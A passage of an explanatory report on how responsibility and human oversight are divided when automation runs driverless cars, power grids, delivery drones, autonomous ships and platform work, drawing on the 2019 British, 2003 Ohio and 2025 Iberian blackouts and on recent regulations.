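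Drivers who took over more often, or steered further from the automation's path, did not clearly feel more responsible. In Douer and Meyer's laboratory experiments, by contrast, people's ratings of their own responsibility followed their measured contribution quite closely. In written answers, one driver reported feeling less responsible when the wheel seemed to force a move, and another when they had let go of it.

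The researchers treat the experiment's results as preliminary evidence for their method. The participants were aged 23 to 36, came from the university and could not use the pedals. The researchers had also told them all that the automation might cause a collision. Each drive lasted less than two minutes, so the study cannot show what happens to a safety driver who has watched a car drive well for six hours.

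### How other countries divide the duties

Engineers grade automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a person supervises constantly, as in the Delft simulator. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions but may prompt a person to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions it was built for.

Germany's 2021 law on Level 4 vehicles gives a central role to a technical supervisor, a person who works outside the car and may oversee several cars. When a car meets something it cannot resolve, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor can also switch the car off, and must contact the passengers if it has stopped. The car must reject any instruction that would endanger people. The vehicle's owner must maintain it and ensure that someone does the supervisor's job. Naming an individual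 makes it clear whom to ask after a mistake, but a supervisor who sees the road only through the car's cameras could take the blame for something the cameras did not show. The British scheme avoids this risk by licensing an organisation.

In Japan, a company that wants to run a Level 4 service needs a permit from the local public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who can be on board or at a remote site. Since 2023, Japanese traffic law has not counted this kind of operation as driving, so the supervisor does not take on all of a driver's duties. The law is most specific about what the supervisor must do after a crash, which is to alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene, because there may be nobody on board to help an injured pedestrian.

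California has concentrated on traffic offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice carries no fine, but it goes to the state's motor vehicle department, which can restrict a company's permit, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from freeways. For a large company, losing access to roads is probably a stronger reason to fix its software than a ticket. The system only works if officials look for patterns, since a hundred illegal U-turns by one program result from a single fault.

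China's 2026 draft concerns Level 3 cars, in which someone sits at the wheel and must respond to takeover requests. Two such models had already received approval in December 2025 for selected roads in Beijing and Chongqing. As with Britain's user-in-charge, the difficulty is that having a person in the driving seat makes it tempting to hold them responsible for everything, including what happens in the seconds before they could have understood the request.

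### What remote staff can do

A driverless car usually has support from people outside it. In remote assistance, someone in an operations centre helps the software with a problem, for example by identifying an object or suggesting a way around an obstacle. The software still drives the car and makes the final decision. In remote driving, the person in the centre steers and brakes, and faces risks that a driver in the car doesn't, such as a delayed signal, a lost connection or a poor view of the surroundings.

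Britain limits remote assistance in its driverless pilots to advice. The guidance for emergency services in the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) says that when assistance does not amount to driving, liability may fall on the organisation, depending on the facts. A safety driver who controls or oversees the car would normally be liable as its driver. An outsider who takes manual control, such as a firefighter moving a stalled taxi to clear the road, also becomes liable for the vehicle's movements until somebody else takes over.

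Advice and driving can be hard to separate. Suppose a car stops behind a van and asks a remote assistant whether the van is parked. The assistant glances at the video and answers yes, the car pulls out, and the van starts moving and hits its side. The assistant's answer largely determined what the car did, even though the assistant never touched a control. A rule that counts only steering and braking as driving would treat this person as an adviser. That is fair if the company chose the question, the camera angle and the few seconds allowed for an answer, but the company should then be held responsible for those choices.

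Outsiders know little about the remote staff who assist self-driving cars. When the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about these staff in 2026, none would say how often their cars needed help. Tesla said that its staff could drive a car directly at low speed as a last resort, while Waymo said that its assistants could not drive its cars. Waymo also reported having about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, with some of the assistants based in the Philippines.

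### How many staff a fleet needs

The number that the companies kept back is essential for working out whether a fleet has enough people. On average, the number of assistants busy at any moment is:

busy staff = number of cars × length of each request ÷ time between requests

For a fleet of 1,000 cars that each need one minute of help every two hours, the formula gives 1,000 × 1 ÷ 120, or about 8 assistants busy at any moment, on average. The company would need more than that because requests come in bunches. If requests arrive at random, 15 assistants could answer about 97% of them immediately.

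If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and each car requests help every five minutes, the company would need 200 assistants (1,000 cars × 1 minute per request ÷ 5 minutes), but it still has only 15.

| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Time between one car's requests | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Requests per minute | About 8 | 200 |
| Assistants needed on average | About 8 | 200 |
| Assistants on duty | 15 | 15 |

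If each car stops until an assistant responds, the queue grows until it includes nearly the whole fleet, even if no assistant makes a mistake and every car acts cautiously. Fifteen assistants can help 15 cars a minute, and each car then drives for four minutes before it needs help again. At any moment, about 60 cars would be driving, 15 would be getting help, and some 925 would be waiting, for about an hour each. Many of the waiting cars would be at junctions, blocking buses and ambulances.

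San Francisco saw a milder version of this on 20 December 2025, when a large power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The company later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in a burst, staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service, then changed the software to give cars information about power cuts and let them proceed more decisively.

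A company can prepare for such a day by keeping more staff on call, by designing cars that request help less often, or by having cars pull over somewhere harmless when the queue gets too long. Spare staff cost money, cars that request help less often will sometimes go ahead when they should have waited, and parked cars leave passengers stranded. Managers and engineers choose among these options months in advance, so they have far more influence over the outcome than the assistant who answers the two-hundredth call. Britain's Department for Transport has asked what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support. A limit based on a normal day's average would let the invented company run its 1,000 cars with 15 people.

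## Power grids and decisions made in advance

A driverless taxi that needs help can stop and wait for a person, as some did in San Francisco when the traffic lights went out, but a power grid cannot. Its wires store almost no electricity, so power stations must produce what customers use at every moment, and a serious mismatch can spread across a country in seconds. Nobody can approve each action at that speed, so the people who run grids make many of their most important decisions in advance, when they choose the settings of automatic equipment, the limits within which the grid may operate, and the order in which customers lose power in an emergency.

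### How much time people have

Grid engineers mainly watch frequency and voltage. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. It is almost the same across a connected grid. It falls when customers use more power than power stations supply, because the generators slow down under the load. Voltage, loosely the electrical pressure in the wires, varies from place to place, so a voltage problem usually needs a local remedy.

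| Time available | What acts | What people settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a reading crosses a limit | The limit, and how long to wait before disconnecting |
| Seconds | Automatic frequency control, which adjusts the output of power stations and batteries | How much spare output to hold, and who provides it |
| Minutes | Operators, who switch lines and call on power stations | Procedures, training and the authority to cut off customers |
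| A day to several years | Planners, who schedule power stations and design the network | Which failures the grid has to survive |

An operator who switches a line is in the loop, one who watches the frequency control is on the loop, and a planner is over the loop. Relays have to act without waiting for any of them, because a short circuit can wreck a transformer before anyone reads the alarm.

### From a falling frequency to the people who chose the threshold

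Lightning struck a power line north of London on the afternoon of 9 August 2019. A gas-fired power station and an offshore wind farm lost output almost at once, and many small generators disconnected themselves. Britain's grid operator held enough reserve to replace the largest single source of power, but the combined loss was bigger. The frequency dropped to 48.8 hertz in little over a minute. Relays at local substations then cut off about a million customers, a step called load shedding. The frequency recovered, and all the customers had power again within about 45 minutes.

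Nobody approved the disconnections that afternoon, but it is possible to identify who was responsible for them. Britain's Grid Code, the rulebook for everyone connected to the network, required local network companies to disconnect about 5% of demand when the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and more at lower frequencies. The companies had fitted the relays and chosen which substations would be disconnected first. The industry proposes changes to the code, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, approves or rejects them. Changes to voltage limits go through a similar process. NESO, the national system operator, records in its *Final Modification Report GSR036* that an expert panel unanimously recommended a change to these limits and then sent it to Ofgem to decide.

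A shopkeeper who lost power in 2019 could therefore ask the network company why it chose that street, the operator why it held so little reserve, and Ofgem why it accepted the rules. This comes close to meeting the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because somebody at each organisation understood the setting and had the authority to change it.

The chain did not cover everything that went wrong. Two types of commuter train shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, and about thirty trains could not move again until a technician arrived, so passengers sat in them for hours. The people who wrote the load-shedding rules had no control over the train setting that stranded the passengers.

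### The alarm that failed in Ohio

Operators can use the minutes they have only if they know that something is wrong. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators did not notice and took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well, which was an unusual form of automation bias. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall, and each line's failure pushed more current onto the others. Neighbouring companies phoned to report odd readings, but the operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms.

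Shortly after 4:05, a relay disconnected a fourth line because its settings treated the heavy current as a short circuit. Within about eight minutes, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. A joint U.S.-Canadian task force later concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line was disconnected. To do that, an operator would have had to deliberately black out much of both cities, even though no alarm had warned of a wider blackout.

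American reliability rules were voluntary at the time. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and since 2007 regulators have been able to fine companies that break them. The standards require control rooms to use certified operators, who must pass an exam and keep up their training. The standards also give operators clear authority to act in an emergency. The task force also wanted operators protected from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines. That seems wise, because an operator who blacks out Cleveland and saves the rest of the grid can't easily prove afterwards that the blackout was necessary.

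### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

Before the blackout of 28 April 2025, by contrast, the operators knew that the grid was unsettled and had spent half an hour trying to steady it. Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. in the most severe European blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, reports the findings of a 49-member investigation. The Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) gives more detail on what the operators did before the blackout.

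The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power on balance, while a lightly loaded one produces it (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

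The day before, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten nuclear and gas plants to adjust the voltage continuously. Two of them were in the southwest, which has a lot of solar power.

| Time | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April, 19:47 | One of the two southwestern plants becomes unavailable after a breakdown | Plant owner |
| 20:36 | Another unit stays on to control voltage in Andalusia, but only from midnight to 2:00 | Grid operator |
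| 28 April, 12:03 | Voltage and power begin to swing back and forth, mainly in Iberia, for nearly five minutes | Faulty controls, probably at one solar plant |
| 12:04–12:08 | Four reactors go off, five more lines come on, and exports to France fall | Grid operators |
| 12:19 | A second oscillation begins, with Iberia swinging against the rest of the European grid | A known weakness of the European grid |
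| 12:17–12:25 | Four more reactors go off, two more lines come on, and exports fall again | Grid operators |
| 12:26 | A gas plant in the south gets the order to start, but cannot be ready until 14:00 | Grid operator |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as wind and solar output drops | Mostly automatic controls |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation | Relay |
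| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnect across the southwest and in Segovia | Mostly relays |
| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Load shedding begins, and the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | Relays |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage on the peninsula reaches zero | |

The operators' measures against the oscillations worked, and several came from a protocol the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed in advance. But the extra lines and the lower exports reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage. The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down at times, so operators had switched off reactors they would soon need again. According to the Spanish government, voltages appear to have stayed within the official limits until 12:30. Bialek describes the direct cause of the blackout as an overlooked interaction between the oscillations and voltage control.

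After 12:32, the solar and wind plants made the problem worse. Most of them absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When they produced less, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose. The higher voltage disconnected more plants, which raised it further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation was lost in about 78 seconds.

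The loss of so much generation finally made the frequency fall, and the relays began to shed load. Load shedding had saved the grid in Britain in 2019. In Spain it probably made things worse, because the disconnected customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power and their demand had kept the lines loaded. The European panel found that the emergency plans had worked as their designers intended. The designers had prepared for a shortage of power, but the first problem in Spain was too much voltage.

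The European scale for classifying incidents had a similar gap. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, and the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria either.

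### What people had already decided

By 12:32, people's influence on the outcome came almost entirely from choices they had made months or years earlier. One was the voltage limit. Spain allowed its main 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. That left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts, compared with 15 or 20 under the 420-kilovolt limit that Portugal and most of Europe use. Each limit might look reasonable to the engineer responsible for it, so someone has to compare them to see the danger.

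Spain had also chosen not to use its renewable plants to control voltage, although it had required them to be capable of this for many years, according to slides by EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry. The operator planned to start using that capability in the last quarter of 2025. Portugal already required such plants to help control the voltage, and no generators disconnected there until Spain's cascade was well under way. This suggests that the rules made a difference, although the two countries also had different plants running that day.

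Spain's reactors also depended on manual switching. When the voltage began its final rise, the operators had connected about 58% of the reactor capacity, and they didn't have time to connect the rest. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically. People would still have to decide at what voltage each reactor switches on, but they would do so in advance.

The rules required conventional plants to deliver a specified amount of reactive power at least 75% of the time, but several large plants fell short. They faced no financial penalty, and the rule did not say how quickly they had to react. Some plants had protective relays that disconnected them at voltages the rules required them to withstand. In certain cases the relays acted instantly, so even a brief spike could disconnect the plant. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have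 prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to sudden changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

### The dispute over blame

Each of the main parties could point to a setting that another party was responsible for. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, defended its planning in *The SO presents its report* (2025) by saying that it always assumes power plants will meet their legal obligations. It blamed plants that had disconnected wrongly or failed to control the voltage. The power companies replied that Red Eléctrica knew about the voltage problems, according to El Món's *La CNMC expedienta Naturgy, Iberdrola, Endesa i Repsol per l'apagada general*. INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute whose analysis used data from the companies' trade association, added that a fuller account would need information that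 only Red Eléctrica had.

Both sides may be right. A plant that disconnects too early is at fault even if the operator has been careless. But Red Eléctrica's assumption is a weak defence, because the company could have checked it. The European panel criticised the lack of real-time monitoring of the gap between the reactive power plants delivered and the amount the operator expected, according to Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores a Red Eléctrica y las grandes energéticas* (2026).

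The government was not neutral either, because it shares responsibility for the rules that the blackout investigation examined. Sara Aagesen, the energy minister, chaired the investigating committee, which criticised both the operator's planning and the plants' performance. The committee relied on companies to provide information voluntarily, and only one of the 67 it asked allowed it to publish their data. When reporters asked whether the head of the grid operator should resign, Aagesen said the report was an analysis, not "any kind of trial", according to NDTV's *'Overvoltage' Caused April Blackout, Spain Says*. The European panel also declined to assign liability and left that to national authorities.

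Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, took up that task on 17 April 2026, when it opened about twenty penalty cases, five each against Naturgy, Iberdrola and Endesa and the rest against companies including Red Eléctrica. More followed within a week. CNMC (2026) cautions that the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to anyone, and some concern conduct on other days. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close around fifty cases by March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. By early December 2026 it had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases involve alleged breaches in the most serious category, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company.

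A company may therefore be penalised for ignoring a voltage rule without anyone having established how much its breach contributed to the blackout. This is a sensible way to enforce role responsibility, since the company had to follow the rule whether or not a blackout occurred. It is less satisfying for a restaurant owner who lost a day's food and wants to know who caused the blackout. The argument in this case has been mostly about organisations and their settings, and the shift operators have not become the moral crumple zone.

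### AI in the control room

Automatic equipment has run much of the grid for decades, but most of it follows fixed rules. Control rooms have so far used AI that learns from data mainly to inform staff decisions. Britain's grid operator uses it to forecast solar output, which helps staff decide how much other generation to keep ready. TenneT, the Dutch grid company, has developed a tool that generates several options for reconfiguring the next day's grid, and planners choose among them. In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI program that searches reports of equipment outages and summarises them for staff. This could save staff a good deal of reading, but it is a much more limited role than operating grid equipment.

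The French grid company RTE runs competitions in which software controls a simulated grid. In one of them, the software could warn a human operator when it had low confidence in its plan, but each warning used up part of a limited attention budget. The organisers included the operator because they did not expect grid companies to let such software work alone any time soon. The budget is useful because constant warnings would overwhelm the operator, as requests for help can overwhelm a robotaxi fleet's remote staff during a power cut.

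With advisory tools, an operator or planner has to approve each proposal and remains responsible for it. The EU's AI Act will add oversight duties for AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. On 28 April, about ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise in voltage. If a program had forecast the rise, the operators might have reconnected reactors in that time. Once the cascade had started, only equipment already authorised to act without further approval could have helped.

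Letting AI act in those last seconds would change how people can be held responsible for decisions on the grid. Anyone can look up the British threshold of 48.8 hertz, argue that it should be 48.9, and find out who has the power to change it. A neural network trained to decide when to disconnect customers may contain no such number. A grid company could keep some of the benefit by using AI to find new thresholds, which engineers would test and a regulator would approve before any relay used them. This would be slower than letting AI act directly, and might work less well in some emergencies. But none of the European panel's main remedies for the Iberian failures needs AI, so there is little reason yet to give up rules that people can inspect and challenge.

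### Too many owners and too many combinations

Presets let people argue about hard choices while they have time to think. Before an emergency, a regulator can consider whether a hospital should be exempt from load shedding, or how much customers should pay for safety. Red Eléctrica put the cost of operations since the blackout at 666 million euros, or about 4 cents a day for each consumer, El Món reports. Spaniards can debate whether the extra security is worth it, a question no operator could have weighed at 12:33 on the day of the blackout.

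The arrangement works less well when the owner of a setting never really chose it. The European panel found that some large generators appeared to use the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, and few householders could say at what voltage theirs will disconnect. According to EPRI's summary of the findings, many larger plants connect through substations owned by third parties, whose own relays disconnected during the cascade. The Spanish committee sometimes struggled to identify who represented the companies that shared such a substation. pv magazine reports that missing fault records and a lack of data on small solar installations left the cause of some disconnections unknown, so nobody can trace those disconnections back to a person.

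Examining how settings interact is harder still. Grid planners commonly use a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 such cases to check, but 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that the circumstances of 28 April went far beyond N-1. That is true but only a partial excuse, because the plants reacted to the same rising voltage rather than failing independently. Many had similar settings, so planners could have tested that one condition without going through millions of combinations.

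The European panel's proposals address some of this. They include checks on protection settings, a review after every unexpected disconnection, and joint emergency exercises for grid companies and power producers. The panel also wants the plants that restart a dead grid to be tested under realistic conditions every three years, because several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid had failed. These recommendations are voluntary. The CNMC has since warned that Spain has never fully tested its restoration process, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. A complete test would be hard to arrange because it would require cutting power to the whole country first.

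## Logistics and the move from individual operators to organisations

A parcel can pass through equipment that belongs to several firms, each of which can scan it. The scans show who had the parcel at a given moment, but they rarely show what happened to it then or whether the person holding it could have done anything about it.

### One parcel and four handovers

Ines lives on an island and orders a blood glucose meter online. The retailer keeps its stock in an automated warehouse that another company runs. The retailer pays a delivery company, which hires other firms for the journey. A courier who gets his jobs from an app drives the parcel to the port, an uncrewed cargo ship takes it to the island, and a drone flies it to her garden.

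| Stage | Who controls the parcel | Who knows its state | Who normally answers for loss or injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Warehouse company, through its robots | Warehouse company, which weighs and photographs the meter before sealing the box | Warehouse company, to the retailer for loss and to its staff for injury |
| First handover: van | Courier, on a route the app sets | The platform knows where the box is, and the courier sees only its outside | Delivery company for loss; the courier, his employer or the van's insurer for a crash |
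| Second handover: ship | Shipping company, with a captain ashore | Shipping company, which tracks the container but not the conditions inside | Shipping company |
| Third handover: drone | Drone company, through its flight software | Drone company, which tracks the flight | Drone company |
| Fourth handover: garden | Nobody, until Ines comes home | Drone company, which has a photograph of the drop | Retailer for loss, until Ines has the parcel |

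The meter arrives on time but reads much too low because it got too hot on the way. The van may have stood in the sun while the courier waited at the port, or the container may have overheated on deck. Nobody measured the temperature in either place. Each firm has an accurate scan showing that it passed on an undamaged box.

Under consumer law in the EU and Britain, the retailer normally bears the risk until the buyer has the goods, so Ines should have little trouble getting a new meter. Finding out who damaged the first one is harder, and no firm has much reason to try. If each of the four firms that handle the parcel damages one in 1,000, each can report a success rate of 99.9%, but about one customer in 250 still gets a damaged parcel. No one is responsible for reducing that figure unless a contract assigns the job.

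### What contracts can settle

Commercial contracts deal with this mainly by making one firm responsible for the others. The delivery company takes responsibility for the whole journey, so the retailer can claim from it without knowing which subcontractor was at fault. The delivery company then tries to recover the money. The CMR convention, a 1956 treaty on international road haulage, likewise makes a carrier responsible for everyone whose services it uses. It also presumes that goods looked sound when the carrier took them, unless the carrier noted a defect. This gives drivers a reason to look at a box before signing for it, though looking would not have revealed the heat damage.

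Contracts and treaties also limit how much the delivery company can recover. The CMR cap is 8.33 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies) per kilogram, or roughly ten euros. For a half-kilogram meter, the company could recover about five euros, far less than an investigation would cost. Such caps make sense for firms that carry thousands of parcels and want cheap insurance, but they also make it cheaper to pay for spoiled meters all summer than to find the hot van. The delivery company could change this by putting a temperature sensor in every box of medical goods and requiring its subcontractors to share the readings.

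A contract binds only the firms that signed it. If the drone drops the parcel on Ines's neighbour, an agreement between the drone company and the delivery company may determine which of them pays, but it can't take away his claim. His case would depend partly on what aviation rules required and who had to comply with them.

### From the remote pilot to the drone company

In the United States, a small commercial drone normally has a certified remote pilot who keeps it in sight and has the final say over the flight. Companies that want to fly beyond the pilot's sight have had to seek exemptions case by case. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed general rules for such flights, known as Part 108. The proposed rules cover the certification of operators, remote identification and the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *FAA Invites Fresh Input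 On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Under the FAA's proposal, the company would hold the permission to fly and answer for the operation. It would have to fill two supervisory posts:

- **Operations supervisor:** the person responsible for the safety of the company's flights as a whole, including whether staff have the right training and follow the rules.
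- **Flight coordinator:** a person who watches flights as they happen and steps in when necessary.

Neither the coordinator nor the supervisor would need a pilot's certificate, because the drone flies itself. In the terms used for traffic lights, the coordinator is on the loop and the supervisor is over the loop.

Suppose a gust tips Ines's drone and the parcel falls on her neighbour. Under the older rules, investigators would ask whether the pilot should have taken off. Under Part 108, they would have to ask who set the maximum wind speed, how many drones the coordinator was watching, and whether the screen showed the gust in time for the coordinator to respond. These questions are better because their answers apply to every flight the company makes.

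The proposal would also shift a duty onto people outside the company. Drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old crop-spraying plane without a transmitter would have to give way to a drone that may be very hard to see. More than half of the first-round comments dealt with this part of the proposal, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. ("BVLOS" stands for beyond visual line of sight.) A transmitter would solve the problem, but the pilot would have to pay for it. The FAA's summary of the issues included portable devices as an option.

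The rules are not yet final. A presidential order had called for them by 1 February 2026, but a government shutdown and a second round of comments delayed them. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations received the final version on 10 July and still had it on 3 December. Congress has set a deadline of 7 December. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the transport department, said in July that the published proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The supervisory posts will therefore probably survive, though their exact duties could change.

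### A captain for a ship without a crew

Shipping regulators have kept an individual in charge. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July, but governments may choose whether to apply it. They will gather experience with it, and IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

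The code requires a human master, the legal term for a ship's captain, however much of the work the software does. Its text appears in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The master is responsible for safe operation at all times and may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. The master must have the means to intervene and must receive the ship's alerts. The master must also approve any voyage plan, or any change to one, before the navigation software uses it. The master still has a duty to help people in distress, so a ship without a crew needs a plan for rescuing someone from the water and a way for that person to talk to the remote centre.

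Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. A master who takes over should first have enough time to understand the situation. This addresses a weakness in the rules for self-driving cars, where a person may become responsible ten seconds after an alarm. However, the code does not specify how long the master should have, and an emergency may not leave enough time.

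### One master, several ships

Shipping companies could save a good deal of money if one master ashore could be responsible for several ships. The code does not settle whether this is allowed. It limits each ship to one master at a time but does not limit how many ships one master may have.

Governments have more than once put off deciding when one master can oversee several ships. In April 2023 a working group agreed that a master could be responsible for more than one ship "under certain conditions" but left the conditions for later, according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*. Nobody had set them two years later, as Germany, Britain, seafarers' organisations and others pointed out in a draft paper, the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). They suggested keeping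 the existing staffing principles for now and studying the idea once the voluntary code was in use. In May 2026 the safety committee also saw no need yet for separate rules on delegating a master's tasks, according to the main part of IMO's report.

For now, the country where a ship is registered seems to make the decision, and it also approves the ship's staffing. The code offers some guidance. A remote centre that runs several ships needs a separate staffing document for each and a joint watchkeeping plan approved by every country concerned. If the centre's operators are approved to control one ship and the company adds a second, officials may need to review the original assumptions. Screens that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let staff pass a ship's alerts to a colleague.

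Under the code, dedicated operators "including the master" should be able to take control in an emergency until it is over. A master with several ships could not do this for two at once. Suppose each ship needs the master's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. With two ships, both would need the master at once for about four minutes a day on average. With six, at least two would need the master at once for about 47 minutes a day. These overlaps would be much longer if a storm hit the whole fleet.

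Extra staff would help less with ships than with driverless taxis, where any assistant can take the next call. A ship has one master, so a colleague can take full responsibility only after a transfer of command. The code calls for time to make that transfer, which an emergency may not allow. It might therefore be sensible to let one master run several ships only if a second qualified master is already following each of them.

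### What changes when a company replaces a person

Making a company responsible places the duty on the party that makes most of the decisions. A drone company chooses the software, the wind limit and the number of drones per coordinator, and it can correct a fault across the whole fleet, which changes much more than replacing a careless pilot. A company also has more money for compensation than most pilots, and it can notice a pattern across a hundred small incidents when each pilot would have seen only one. Britain relies on similar reasoning when it licenses operators of driverless vehicles.

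Under international safety law, a shipowner may not stop a ship's master from taking a decision the master considers necessary for safety at sea. Under the new code, companies are to maintain this overriding authority. A master who thinks the weather is too dangerous can therefore refuse to sail, even if the owner would lose income. If a company holds all the responsibility instead, the same people weigh the danger against the income, and an employee who disagrees may have no special right to stop them.

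Knowledge can also be split between employees in a company. One employee may have seen that the drones drift in crosswinds, while the employee who sets the wind limit has never heard about it. A pilot in the field would have known about both the drift and the limit. Naming an operations supervisor helps only if the supervisor gets such reports and can ground the fleet. Without that power, the supervisor could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent.

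The two approaches suit different kinds of work. A delivery drone flies for a few minutes, often alongside many others, and most of the important work happens before take-off. A ship's voyage lasts days, which leaves time for judgement, and a mistake can do far more harm than losing a parcel. It therefore makes sense to rely on a company for drones and a master for ships. This reasoning is weaker if one master is in charge of ten ships, because that job is closer to an operations supervisor's than a captain's.

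The IMO's code regulates companies as well as masters. *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, by the ship certification company DNV, points out that the code widens regulation from the ship to the remote centre, the data link and the people who operate them. The code is less clear about who is liable. One government wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly without proof of fault for highly autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability.

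### Workers who take orders from software

The courier who drove Ines's parcel to the port has the opposite problem from the drone company's staff. He still bears an individual's responsibilities, but an app assigns his jobs, sets his route and determines whether he may keep working. If he is self-employed, he may also have to pay for the van and go without sick pay.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, tries to bring platform workers' responsibilities closer to their actual influence. It presumes that workers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, and the platform must then prove otherwise. A contract that calls them self-employed carries little weight if the app in effect manages them, according to *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), an article from the legal publisher The Legal 500.

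Couriers often work through subcontractors, which could let a platform avoid these duties. The directive therefore requires equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, and lets countries make the platform and the intermediary jointly liable. Poland's draft law would go further by extending the presumption of employment to intermediaries, as The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) explains.

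Under the directive, human oversight covers the software's effects on everyone who works through the platform. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives taking part. It must have enough staff to do this, with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it may not punish them for doing so. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the software or switching it off.

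Human review concerns a single decision. Suppose the app marks the courier as unreliable because he reached the port late three times, when the port had closed its gate. The software may not close his account by itself, because the directive requires a person to make that decision. The platform must give him written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person who can discuss it with him. If he asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate him.

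These duties are more specific than a general promise to keep a human in the loop. The protection against punishment is especially useful, since a reviewer who reinstates too many couriers may otherwise look like a poor employee. But most couriers cannot rely on the new rules yet. Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, had put the directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites a survey by EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

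A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted only three, leaving out Lithuania, and found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and the court may fine them. This gives governments a reason to hurry but does little for a courier who loses his account this winter. A directive does not by itself create duties for a private company, so in most countries he will have to rely on older law.

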